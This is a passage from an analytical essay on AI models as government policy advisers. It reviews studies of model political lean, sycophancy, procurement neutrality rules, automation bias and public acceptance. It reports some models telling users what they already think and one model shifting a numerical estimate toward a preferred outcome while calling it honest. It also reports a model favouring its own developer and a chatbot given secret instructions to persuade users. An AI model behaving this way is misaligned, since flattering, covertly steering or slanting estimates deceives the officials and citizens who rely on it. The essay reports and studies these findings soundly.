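| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% | 1% |
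| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% | 42% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% | 0% |

The last column covers all the subjects, not only policy, and counts replies that criticized the user's position one-sidedly.

On policy, only Grok pushed its own side hard. Three models mostly repeated the user's view back to her with better arguments, and two usually declined to reach a verdict. The models' own pull was more than four times as strong on moral dilemmas as on policy. Repeating the user's view is also dangerous for a government, because a minister who consults such a model will become surer of what she already thought. This repetition may partly explain why South Korean politicians got contrary answers from Gemini.

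Across all the subjects, replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly 46 percent of the time when she leaned against the model's side, and 16 percent of the time when she agreed with it. Challenging a minister is part of an adviser's job, but an even-handed adviser would challenge her about equally in both cases. In the version where somebody else had raised the question, 85 percent of the critical replies gave the user no sign that the model had a side. When the decision was the user's own, the models stated a view in 15 percent of all replies, up from 8 percent.

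Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse have almost identical results in the table's policy columns, yet when the researchers forced a choice, Muse took a strong side on 73 percent of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4 percent. Muse stated no view of its own in any of its 282 scored policy replies, so a reader could not tell from them whether it had no opinion or had left its opinion out.

The researchers could also examine the internal activity of the three models whose developers publish the trained files. They used Ministral's activity to predict which side it would pick with 88 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 53 percent, although its policy replies followed the user almost perfectly. Pushing the internal activity in the opposite direction reversed the advice of both Ministral and Qwen. This is good evidence that these models represent a side internally even when their replies don't show it.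 The evidence doesn't cover GPT, Claude or Grok, which the researchers could access only through their developers' services.

The experiment has limits that matter for government use. The researchers wrote only one English template for each way of asking, limited each conversation to one exchange, and always had the user state a lean. An official who writes three pages of background, or who hides her own view, might get different advice. Language models scored the responses, and nobody compared their scores with human judgments. The model's "own side" is only the side it picks when forced to choose.

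### Leaning in the facts

Officials may not avoid the problem by asking only technical questions, because a model's values can also affect its estimates (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026, *Value Leakage*). The researchers asked how many spots all living giraffes have, and added that the user would give money to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate passed a threshold. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million spots, which was above the threshold of 40 million and would have sent the money to the bad cause. It then revised its assumptions several times until it reached 36 million, while continuing to describe its estimate as honest.

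In a more realistic test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when she was thinking of investing in OpenAI. OpenAI's models showed no such bias toward their own developer.

These effects were often small, the tasks were mostly artificial, and few were political. But an estimate of how many deaths a soot limit would prevent also depends on many defensible assumptions. If a model shifted several of them in the same direction, an official who had kept the value choice for herself would still receive a biased estimate.

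### Weighing jobs against inflation

The inflation model used λ for the weight a central banker gives to output, and the health example used w for the weight on the poorest. Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, tried to measure weights of this kind in language models. He told GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, that it was a finance minister, a central bank governor or another decision maker. He gave it staff projections for a policy and asked for a score from 0 (reject) to 100 (adopt). Seven outcomes in the projections could each be high or low, giving 128 combinations. He ran each combination 100 times for each of five policies and collected 64,000 scores.

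High unemployment lowered the score by about 16 points. Greater environmental harm and greater inequality each lowered it by about 14, a higher risk of bank trouble by 13, high public debt by 9 and high inflation by 7. Faster growth raised it by only 3. The effects varied somewhat with the policy, and inflation lowered the score by 13 points when the model played a central banker. Chupilkin also tested the stimulus package on four more models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Unemployment had the largest effect in all of them, from 12 to 42 points.

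He concludes that the models lean left on economic policy, but that conclusion depends heavily on the ranges he chose. High inflation meant 5 percent and low inflation 2 percent, so each percentage point lowered the score by about 2.4 points. Fast growth meant 2 percentage points above the forecast and slow growth meant 0.5, so each percentage point raised the score by about 2. Per percentage point, then, the model gave almost equal weight to inflation and growth. He gave no number for environmental harm. Growth also counts for less when the projections already state unemployment and debt, because governments want growth in large part for the jobs and tax revenue it brings.

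The models date from 2024, and newer ones may weigh the considerations differently. Regardless of the ranges, a single score combined seven considerations in proportions that no minister had chosen. Chupilkin could recover those proportions only by running the question tens of thousands of times, which a cabinet office is unlikely to do before a meeting.

### Inventing reasons for a law

Political bias may not be the main weakness of AI advice on real legislation. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, asked six models to write the official memorandum explaining why each of 15 Romanian legislative proposals is needed. Each model wrote five memoranda per proposal, 450 in all, and another language model compared them with the real ones on a scale from 1 to 5.

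Two OpenAI models and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored just over 4.6 for overall closeness, and three of Meta's Llama models scored between 3.75 and 4. All six did best on laws that carried out European Union directives, where the reasons follow a template. They did worst on laws with a particular local motive, such as one reserving funds for a specific religious institution. For those laws, the models gave plausible general reasons that the real memorandum did not contain. Claude Haiku was good at finding the right types of argument but often filled them with invented article numbers or wrong dates.

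Lucau and Voicu conclude that legislators should worry more about ignorance of context than about stable ideology. Their experiment supports the concern about ignorance, but it cannot support the comparison, because they never measured ideology and because writing the government's justification for a law is a different task from advising on whether the law is a good idea. The judge also scored generously, never below 3, and tended to prefer longer texts.

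Their finding is still relevant to technical framing. If parliament gives money to one religious institution, the reason is probably political, but a fluent memorandum about social and administrative needs makes the decision look like a solution to a problem. The official memoranda may do the same, which makes them a doubtful standard of truth. A model trained to resemble them would learn to present political decisions this way.

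### Do questionnaire results survive?

Most claims that chatbots are left-wing come from political questionnaires or lists of contested issues. In 2026 the *Washington Post* asked leading chatbots about roughly 29 sensitive issues, according to the Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43 percent of the time and both sides 47 percent of the time. It never gave only right-leaning arguments.

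In one study, AI models that leaned left on a political questionnaire moved toward the center when asked to vote on concrete decisions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters find candidates and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All 66 models were to the left of parliament's center. Barmettler then showed nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and asked them to vote. One, Gemini 3.1 Pro, nearly always refused. The other eight agreed mostly with parties of the center and center-right. Their agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 points lower than on the questionnaire, while their agreement with the center-right Liberals was 6 points lower. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

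Grok voted no in 45 of the 48 referendums and a Mistral model in 40, whether the proposal came from the left or the right. Consistently voting no is also a political disposition, since it favors existing law. Some of the shift toward the center occurred because the questionnaire allowed four answers and the referendums only two. Some may also have occurred because models had memorized the results. GPT-5.4 sided with the winners in 47 of the 48 votes, and it could have learned many of the results from its training data.

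Barmettler also found that the language of the question affected how some models voted. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four Swiss languages 98 percent of the time, but the Mistral model did so only half the time. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models in 14 languages and found that wording and answer format could also change a model's apparent position.

The political lean of a model's answers may depend heavily on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), Törnberg and Schimmel put American survey questions to six models and collected 30,990 responses. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of 500 questions that strongly divide the parties. That share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the researchers added that the person asking was a conservative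 Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 percent when the person was described as a progressive Democrat. The models also tended to assume that an unidentified questioner was a researcher or pollster who wanted the Democratic answer.

The models lean left by default, but an official who mentions her party, her boss or her government's program may get quite different advice. Pradhan and colleagues found the same tendency to follow the user in three of their six models. This is arguably a worse fault in an adviser than a steady bias, which a minister can learn to discount, as she would with a think tank. She cannot easily discount a bias that changes with her own opinions.

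### Persuading voters

Researchers have mostly measured how much AI persuades ordinary citizens. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single conversation with one that argued openly.

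Eight weeks with the covert chatbot moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the effects would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller one is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade people, because 40 percent of its users never saw a mention of basic income, even after the researchers changed the platform to encourage talk about economics.

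This is reassuring about voters, who mostly ask chatbots about things other than policy, but less so about officials, who do ask about policy. But an ordinary AI adviser isn't instructed to change anyone's mind, and it pulls people toward its own side much less than a chatbot that openly tries to persuade them. Changed opinions may not lead to changed actions either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which chatbots got participants to sign petitions and give money, but the chatbots' effects on attitudes did not correlate with their effects on actions.

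Warning people about a model's political bias might reduce its influence. According to *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a model persuades less when people think it is politically biased. Pradhan and colleagues are more cautious, citing work in which warning labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence.

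### Who decides what counts as neutral?

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump issued on July 23, requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not take a party's side or slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them.

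The order responded to a real fault in one image generator, which had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. But the order's list of DEI ideas also includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Whether employers discriminate without noticing is largely an empirical question. A model that fairly summarized the research could satisfy the first principle and still seem to violate the second. Whoever decides which principle takes precedence is making a political judgment.

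The exception for judgments that users can find is more promising, because it relies on disclosure where neutrality fails. Yet it would not cover much of what Pradhan and colleagues found. The order bans only judgments that developers build in intentionally, and the researchers could not tell whether developers had intended the differences between their models.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Vendors must supply at least a policy on acceptable use, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased output. Agencies can also ask for the developer's standing instructions to the model and the results of bias tests. A vendor that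 refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their policies, and the guidance expires after two years. Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance in *Lawfare* for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

Putting this into contracts proved hard. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a clause in autumn 2026 after two rounds of public comment. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reported that the clause had dropped most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said could mean very different things to different people. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer,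 thought the cuts showed how unworkable the original requirement was. The Pentagon, by contrast, told buyers in a memo of October 20, 2026, that complying with the principles is mandatory, and gave them model contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

Developers had meanwhile written their own rules. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character it wants Claude to have, says Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and generally keep its opinions on such questions to itself. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave, said the models should not pursue their own agenda with users or flatter them. Claude Sonnet often refused to give a verdict on policy, which fits Anthropic's rule. GPT-5.6 Terra rarely pushed its own side on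 policy, as OpenAI wanted, but it followed the user's side much more closely than a rule against flattery would suggest.

Both companies also published tests in late 2025. Anthropic's compares a model's arguments for opposing sides, and OpenAI's uses slanted versions of the same question. A test like Anthropic's resembles the task that all six models passed in the Amazon experiment. A vendor could therefore show an agency excellent scores for a model that leans politically when an official asks it for advice. OMB's guidance mentions "prompt pairs" as an example of a bias test, so agencies may well accept such scores.

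### Can a model be neutral?

There is evidence for the view that neutrality is achievable. Every model in the Amazon experiment could argue for a side it would not pick, so the technology does not force a model to favor its own. The large differences between models suggest that training can change how much they lean, and canceling the internal signal removed much of the lean in two models. Sometimes a plain instruction is enough. Betley and colleagues found that Anthropic's coding agent stopped favoring certain AI systems when told to grade fairly, though OpenAI's did not. Civil servants may have political views but are expected to treat ministers of different parties alike, and a model can come as close to that standard as a person can. Researchers can also measure how close a model comes, which is difficult with civil servants.

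Critics reply that a model can be neutral only relative to some standard, and people disagree about which one to use. A model could match the average voter, follow current law, reflect expert opinion or give each party equal space. On abortion or immigration, those standards would produce four different answers. Barmettler's models were left-wing compared with the Swiss parliament but centrist judged by their votes. The one that nearly always voted no was neutral between left and right but favored the status quo. Someone must also decide which questions are contested, because giving both sides equal space would be fair on the size of the state but misleading on whether smoking causes cancer.

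The critics are right that advice carries political values when it ends in a recommendation. In the earlier health example, a model that calls program A "most effective" has weighted a healthy year equally for rich and poor. It could give left-wing and right-wing ministers this answer in identical words and pass every test that compares its treatment of the two, but it would still have made the value choice for both. Training can't remove this choice, because any definite answer needs some weighting. A model that declines to recommend avoids the choice but still has to select which facts to mention.

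Even so, it is worth requiring models to treat named sides alike, and tests can show whether they do so when giving advice as well as when writing arguments. Enforcement is more worrying because, under the American rules, the agencies that buy the models judge whether they are neutral, and those agencies answer to a president with policies to defend. An EPA official who asked a model about the agency's decision to stop putting a dollar value on deaths might get the answer that more than precision was at stake. She could reasonably call that useful advice, but her superiors could call it unsolicited ideological content.

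## How do officials and citizens respond to AI advice?

A model's political lean affects policy only if officials act on its advice. Officials also have to consider how the public will react if they follow it, especially when the decision turns out badly.

### Following too readily, or only when it suits

Researchers worry about automation bias, which means following a machine too readily, and about selective adherence, which means following it when its advice fits one's prejudices. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, lists both as risks for civil servants who use AI to design policy.

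Automation bias and selective adherence would affect a value choice differently. Suppose a chatbot calls program A, from the earlier health example, "most effective". A minister with automation bias would accept the answer along with the weights hidden in it. A minister who follows advice selectively would quote the answer if she already preferred A and ignore it if she preferred B. She would still be making the choice herself, but would have a technical-looking reason for it.

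Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, urged researchers to take these biases seriously in government. They had already tested both in the Netherlands, in experiments published in 2023 that used a simple prediction rather than a chatbot. Participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias.

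A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

The researchers then repeated the design with more than 1,300 Dutch civil servants, who showed neither bias. By then, the country was dealing with a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspected that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result is encouraging about officials who are watching for a problem, but it does not show how they behave otherwise. An ethnic stereotype is also easier to recognize as prejudice than an opinion about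 public spending, which an official may regard as common sense.

Officials also seem to like advice that agrees with their professional opinions. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) cites a study, "Just like I thought", in which street-level bureaucrats (officials who deal directly with the public) trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their own judgment. This can be sensible, since an experienced official has good reason to doubt a system that contradicts what she knows, but it also means the system influences her least when she is wrong.

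Chatbots may worsen officials' tendency to follow only the advice they agree with. The older systems gave the same prediction whatever the official hoped to hear, so an official who disagreed had to ignore it. Half of the models that Pradhan and colleagues tested mostly repeated the user's view on policy questions. An official who consults one of those models would seldom get unwelcome advice, and she could sincerely believe that she had followed independent advice.

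### Experiments with language models

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people follow a chatbot when it is right and when it is wrong. In 2025, 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps, the US program that helps poor households buy food, each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a client could deduct travel costs for a medical appointment. Experts had checked the correct answers.

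A control group of 31 caseworkers answered the questions without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could set the accuracy of each caseworker's chatbot anywhere from 53 to 100 percent.

On average, caseworkers answered 49 percent of the questions correctly without a chatbot, 57 percent with chatbots that were right 53 to 73 percent of the time, and 76 percent with chatbots that were right at least 96 percent of the time. Even the least accurate chatbots helped on average because the questions were hard and the caseworkers had to cover many different programs.

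However, on the questions that the control group found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. For example, if 75 percent of caseworkers would have answered a question correctly on their own, only 25 percent would do so after seeing a wrong suggestion.

The same caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot never made a mistake were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the control group. Those with the chatbot could have scored 100 percent by accepting every suggestion. Automation bias is therefore only part of the problem, because people who cannot tell good advice from bad will reject some good advice as well as accept some bad advice. Training them to be more skeptical in general would make them accept less bad advice but reject more good advice.

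*Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied how people evaluate AI suggestions and found that their attitudes toward AI predicted their success better than their demographics did. The participants were not officials, but the result suggests that which staff a department chooses to use a chatbot could matter as much as which chatbot it chooses.

The caseworkers do not decide who receives food stamps, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up, though they can do so at work. A bigger difference from policy advice is that every question had a correct answer, so the researchers could count mistakes and a caseworker could in principle catch one. Nobody can write an answer key for how much weight a policy should give the poorest. An official relies too much on a chatbot if she adopts its weighting but would have rejected it after thinking about it, and a test of accuracy would not detect this.

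A trial in Colorado involved the state's unemployment adjudicators, the officials who decide whether people who have lost or left a job qualify for benefits. When a worker and an employer give different accounts, the adjudicator sends them questions. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a system that suggests topics to pursue, such as an accusation of falling asleep on the night shift, and drafts questions that the adjudicator can edit or delete. They tested it on past cases, and state quality reviewers judged the results.

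Adjudicators who used the system did no better, and worked no faster, than adjudicators in the trial who had no AI, although they rated the system highly and the questions were much better than those in the historical records. The unaided group must also have improved on those records, perhaps because its members knew that reviewers would examine their work. Without this comparison, a department would probably have bought the system. Officials' enthusiasm for an AI adviser is therefore weak evidence that it improves their decisions.

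The system may have reduced differences between adjudicators, which is desirable if a claimant's benefits depend on who handles the case. But consistency does harm if the shared approach is wrong. Deciding which topics to pursue also influences which facts anyone discovers, so a system can affect a decision without making it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, call the wider danger a "monoculture of advice", in which many people consult similar systems and make the same mistakes. They add that varied questions and competing models could prevent it.

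There is much less evidence about officials who choose between policies. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, ran an experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland, but it tested performance on complex tasks, not policy advice. *AI Education as State Capacity* randomly assigned elite bureaucrats in Pakistan to workshops about AI, which made them more willing to adopt it and affected how much money they allocated to digital projects. Exposure to campaigning about AI's unfairness reduced both their willingness and the funding. Senior officials' openness to AI therefore depends partly on who teaches them about it, but the experiment did not test whether they followed AI advice.

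*Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (2026) is the public registration of a trial in Sri Lanka that gives economic policymakers an AI tool for finding research. The researchers plan to measure policymakers' attitudes to evidence, their reported use of it and their use of the tool. These measures could show whether policymakers welcome such a tool, but not whether it changed a policy or concealed a value choice.

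Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno think it is too early to say how widespread delegation to AI is, because most studies record what people say they do or intend to do, and few observe their decisions. They also warn that an official who formally approves each decision may become a rubber stamp unless she has the time, information and incentive to challenge the system. A minister with a dozen papers to read before a Cabinet meeting may lack all three.

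### Does following an algorithm shift the blame?

An official's incentive to challenge AI advice depends partly on who gets the blame when a decision goes badly. Politicians can blame a central bank for high interest rates, and an algorithm might offer an official similar protection. She can point to its recommendation if she followed it, but if she overruled it, she will have to explain why.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked Americans how much they blamed a judge who had given a repeat drunk driver probation instead of jail. In the scenario, the driver then caused another drunk-driving accident that killed a pedestrian. In one version the judge decided alone. In the others, the judge followed or overruled advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

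Following the algorithm's advice did not protect the judge from blame. Respondents blamed a judge who had followed it more than one who had decided alone, by about 9 percent of the rating scale. They blamed a judge who had overruled it about 6 percent more. These two results did not differ significantly from each other or from the results for a probation officer's advice. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but that did not reduce the blame they put on the judge. The extra blame on the judge was small and had no effect on whether respondents would vote for the judge.

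The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,423 more people in 2022, and the differences between judges were no longer statistically significant. The safest conclusion from the two studies is that following an algorithm did little to raise or lower the blame judges received.

The second study gave some clues about why. Some respondents thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had failed to use the judgment that comes with the job, and blamed the judge more for it. One commented that judges "hold the office". South Korean critics made a similar complaint when President Lee quoted Gemini. Among respondents told that the judge had overruled the algorithm, those who trusted experts most assigned about 33 percent more blame than those who trusted them least. An official whose supporters trust experts may therefore find it riskier to reject AI advice.

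Officials can still follow an algorithm because they wrongly believe that it will protect them from blame. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50 percent more likely in borderline cases. Albright's explanation was that judges expected less blame for a mistake if they had followed the recommendation. Ozer and colleagues also cite a school therapist who said he would be unlikely to overrule an AI system's warning that a student might be suicidal, because he could be held liable. Like him, many officials worry more about a manager, a court or a newspaper than about the members of the public who answer surveys.

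The experiment also involved a death and a judge whom everybody could identify. Value choices in policy advice often involve neither. If a chatbot's summary leaves out an option, the people who would have preferred it have nobody to blame. Ozer and colleagues' results are good evidence that an algorithm cannot excuse an obvious disaster, but the experiment did not test whether AI advice can keep people from noticing that an official made a decision at all. Ministers avoided blame in this way in many of the earlier cases of depoliticization.

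### What citizens accept

Citizens respond differently to AI that advises and AI that decides. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich showed this in a German experiment on the European Union, published in 2020. They gave 572 people descriptions of decisions made by EU politicians, by an AI system, or by both together, and asked about input, throughput and output legitimacy.

Respondents thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone, and they tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They saw no difference in the quality of the process or the results between politicians alone and politicians with AI. This is a problem for anyone who hopes AI will gain acceptance by making up for weak participation with good results, as independent agencies have tried to do.

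König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence*, surveyed 1,115 Germans about AI at six levels of authority: handling routine administrative tasks, handling complex administrative tasks, informing political decisions in places such as ministries, helping members of parliament decide, making decisions in place of politicians, and competing in elections. Support generally fell as authority rose, and only routine administration scored above the middle of the five-point scale. Support for letting AI replace politicians or stand for election was very low, although about 10 percent of respondents still rated these roles at or above the midpoint.

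König also asked what kind of democracy people wanted. Their views on this made little difference to whether they accepted AI as an administrator or adviser, which depended mainly on their general optimism about AI. Their views did matter when AI would replace politicians. People who valued competing opinions and the ability to challenge decisions were more opposed, as were those who wanted politics to carry out a single will of the people. Support was higher among people who were content to leave politics to professionals, or who thought politics should simply give people what they currently want.

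People who wanted experts to govern were no more favorable to AI than others, even though scholars often describe government by AI as technocratic. König suggests that these people had human experts in mind. The many Europeans who would like experts to have more power may therefore not welcome AI advisers. Dissatisfaction with politics also explained little of the support for AI, so people who lose faith in politicians are unlikely to turn to AI as a result.

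König's German respondents answered before chatbots such as ChatGPT were in wide use. More recent surveys in Britain and Japan, described in *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, also found that people distinguish AI advice from AI decisions. Respondents were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly opposed to handing it democratic decisions. They seem more accepting of AI advice than König's respondents, who gave it fairly low support. Differences in country, wording or date could explain this, but none of the surveys can show which one does.

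People sometimes prefer a combination of human and machine to a human alone. *Fair governance with humans and machines* (2024) asked how fair people found decisions about policing, school admissions and where to settle refugees. Respondents gave the highest scores to decisions in which a machine made a prediction and a person remained heavily involved, and the lowest to fully automated decisions. These scores partly reflected how accurate people thought each arrangement was.

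AI may also change what people want from the officials who use it. In experiments with a Norwegian citizen panel, *How Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration Shifts Citizens’ Expectations* found that people tended to put less importance on officials' technical expertise when AI supported them. In some cases they put more importance on officials being similar to themselves. One possible reading is that people expect AI to supply the knowledge and want the official to understand their lives and values. If so, citizens distinguish means from ends roughly as Sartori did, and would be disappointed by an official who treated the AI's answer as settling both.

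### Do people trust AI more than politicians?

Some surveys seem to show a public ready to go much further, but the answers may depend on how the question is worded. IE University in Spain reported in 2021 that about half of Europeans would replace members of parliament with AI, with support ranging from about 45 percent in Germany and the Netherlands to 65 percent in Spain. König points out that the question was flawed because it asked whether respondents would reduce the number of representatives and give those seats to an AI, so people who wanted a smaller parliament might have agreed for that reason. When König asked directly whether AI should make decisions in place of politicians, few Germans were in favor.

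The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that surveys people around the world about AI, has reported that respondents trust their AI chatbot more than they trust their elected representatives. Another survey found that people trust AI about as much as they trust politicians, advertising executives and social media influencers. These findings are easier to reconcile if people distinguish a chatbot they use every day from "AI" as an industry or an idea, much as voters can like their own representative and dislike the legislature.

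Comparisons of people's trust in chatbots and in representatives are hard to interpret because people rely on the two for different things. Trusting a chatbot to explain a tax form is not the same as trusting a representative to decide whose taxes should rise. Chatbots also have an unfair advantage, because a model that repeats each user's opinion can please people on both sides of a dispute, while a representative has to cast one vote and disappoint somebody. Some of the trust people express in chatbots could disappear if chatbots had to make a single decision for everyone.

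### Why approval does not settle the matter

Even a large majority in favor of AI advice would show only that people perceive it as legitimate. The same is true of public support for any power, but the evidence about AI gives more specific reasons for caution.

People's approval of AI advice depends on how they imagine officials using it. They tend to accept AI as an adviser if a person remains responsible, and they presumably picture somebody who reads the advice critically. But the caseworkers in Los Angeles often abandoned answers they would have got right without the advice. If ministers treat policy advice in the same way, citizens have approved a different arrangement from the one they have. A survey that asks about "AI assistance" cannot detect this, because an official who considers each recommendation and one who signs everything both receive assistance.

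General optimism about AI is also a poor basis for authority. König found that this optimism largely explained who accepted AI in administration and as an adviser to politicians. He concluded that good experiences with commercial AI could eventually have political consequences. But a person's satisfaction with a translation app does not justify a ministry letting a similar system weigh jobs against inflation.

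Presenting a contested decision as a technical question can even lead citizens to approve of AI advice. If they believe that "most effective" describes a fact, they have no reason to object to a machine that identifies the most effective program. If they knew that the answer depends on how competing goals are weighted, they might object to the weighting or agree with it, and any approval would mean more. High approval of an AI adviser could therefore mean that it serves people well, or that they have not noticed the value judgments in its advice.

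Public disapproval alone does not settle whether officials should use algorithms. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) discuss people's tendency to prefer human judgment even when algorithms generally perform better, and warn that federal officials who use algorithms could face serious public resistance. If an algorithm predicts floods more accurately than a forecaster, refusing to use it could lead to deaths, and public disapproval would be hard to defend as the reason. But their definition of better performance includes making better decisions in pursuit of "a specified goal". When the goal is in dispute, preferring a human decision need not be a mistake. They list a desire for agency among the causes of the aversion, and wanting a say over the goal is a reasonable political demand.

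In a democracy, public opinion should count as a reason for representatives to permit or restrict AI advice, but survey responses do not authorize its use. Respondents answer questions somebody else wrote, often about systems they have never seen, and people who disagree with them have no opportunity to persuade them or to reverse the result later. A law passed by an elected parliament after a public debate would give opponents both opportunities, even if it allowed exactly the same use of AI.

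## How far is an AI adviser like an independent agency?

An independent agency usually has public authorization that surveys cannot supply, because a legislature debated and passed the law that created it. An AI adviser usually has none. But both offer politicians knowledge they lack, and both can be hard for their supervisors to check. The table compares them on the points that matter most for legitimacy. It describes a typical agency, although the US Supreme Court has recently weakened some of such agencies' protections.

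| Feature | Independent agency | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | A statute sets its goals and powers | Usually no statute of its own, only a contract, office policies and the user's prompt |
| Appointment | Politicians publicly choose named leaders | Officials buy a model, or get one with their office software |
| Duty to give reasons | The law often requires published reasons | No legal duty; it gives reasons on request, and they may not explain its answer |
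| Court review | Courts can overturn many of its decisions | Courts review the official's decision and may never see the advice |
| Dismissal | Politicians cannot freely remove its leaders | Officials can switch models, if they can still manage without the old one |
| Independence | From elected politicians | From nobody: it depends on its developer, its buyer and often its user's opinions |
| Stability | Fixed terms, procedures and past decisions slow change | A developer's update can change the advice overnight |

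### Mandate and reasons

When the US Congress gives power to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's work. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that people should hand governing tasks to AI in the same way, for specific and limited purposes. The paper is about using AI to regulate AI, but the argument also applies to policy advice.

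The nearest thing an AI adviser has to a mandate is its prompt, which can be more exact than a statute. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to leave an "adequate margin of safety", whereas a health minister could tell a chatbot to count a healthy year for the poorest as two. But Congress voted on the Clean Air Act and anyone can read it, while ministers usually write their prompts in private.

Agencies must also explain themselves. Judges seldom know enough science to tell whether an agency reached the right answer, so they check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not a justification it made up later. Caputo suggests similar requirements for AI. In later work, he warns that the reasons a language model gives may have little to do with how it reached its answer. He adds that human experts have the same weakness, since a claims examiner may not know why she refused somebody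 a benefit. But a court can strike down an EPA rule if it finds the agency's reasons inadequate, while nothing happens when a chatbot's reasons prove false unless an official has adopted them as her own.

### Independence from whom?

Economists' best arguments for independence do not apply to AI advisers. Rogoff's central banker keeps inflation low because she can refuse when the government wants it higher. A minister who dislikes an AI's answer can ignore it, reword the question or try another model, so consulting one gives nobody more reason to believe her promises. Maskin and Tirole's unelected official can tell voters they are wrong because he does not need their votes. An AI adviser that mostly repeats the user's opinion, as several models do, will tend to agree with the minister. The only remaining argument is expertise, which does not justify independence.

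An AI adviser also faces pressures that an agency such as the Federal Reserve does not. A private developer trains the model and writes the rules for its behavior, and a large buyer such as the US government can demand changes. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, point out that a provider can go bankrupt or lose interest in a product, and that a system on which a government depends can be used for blackmail.

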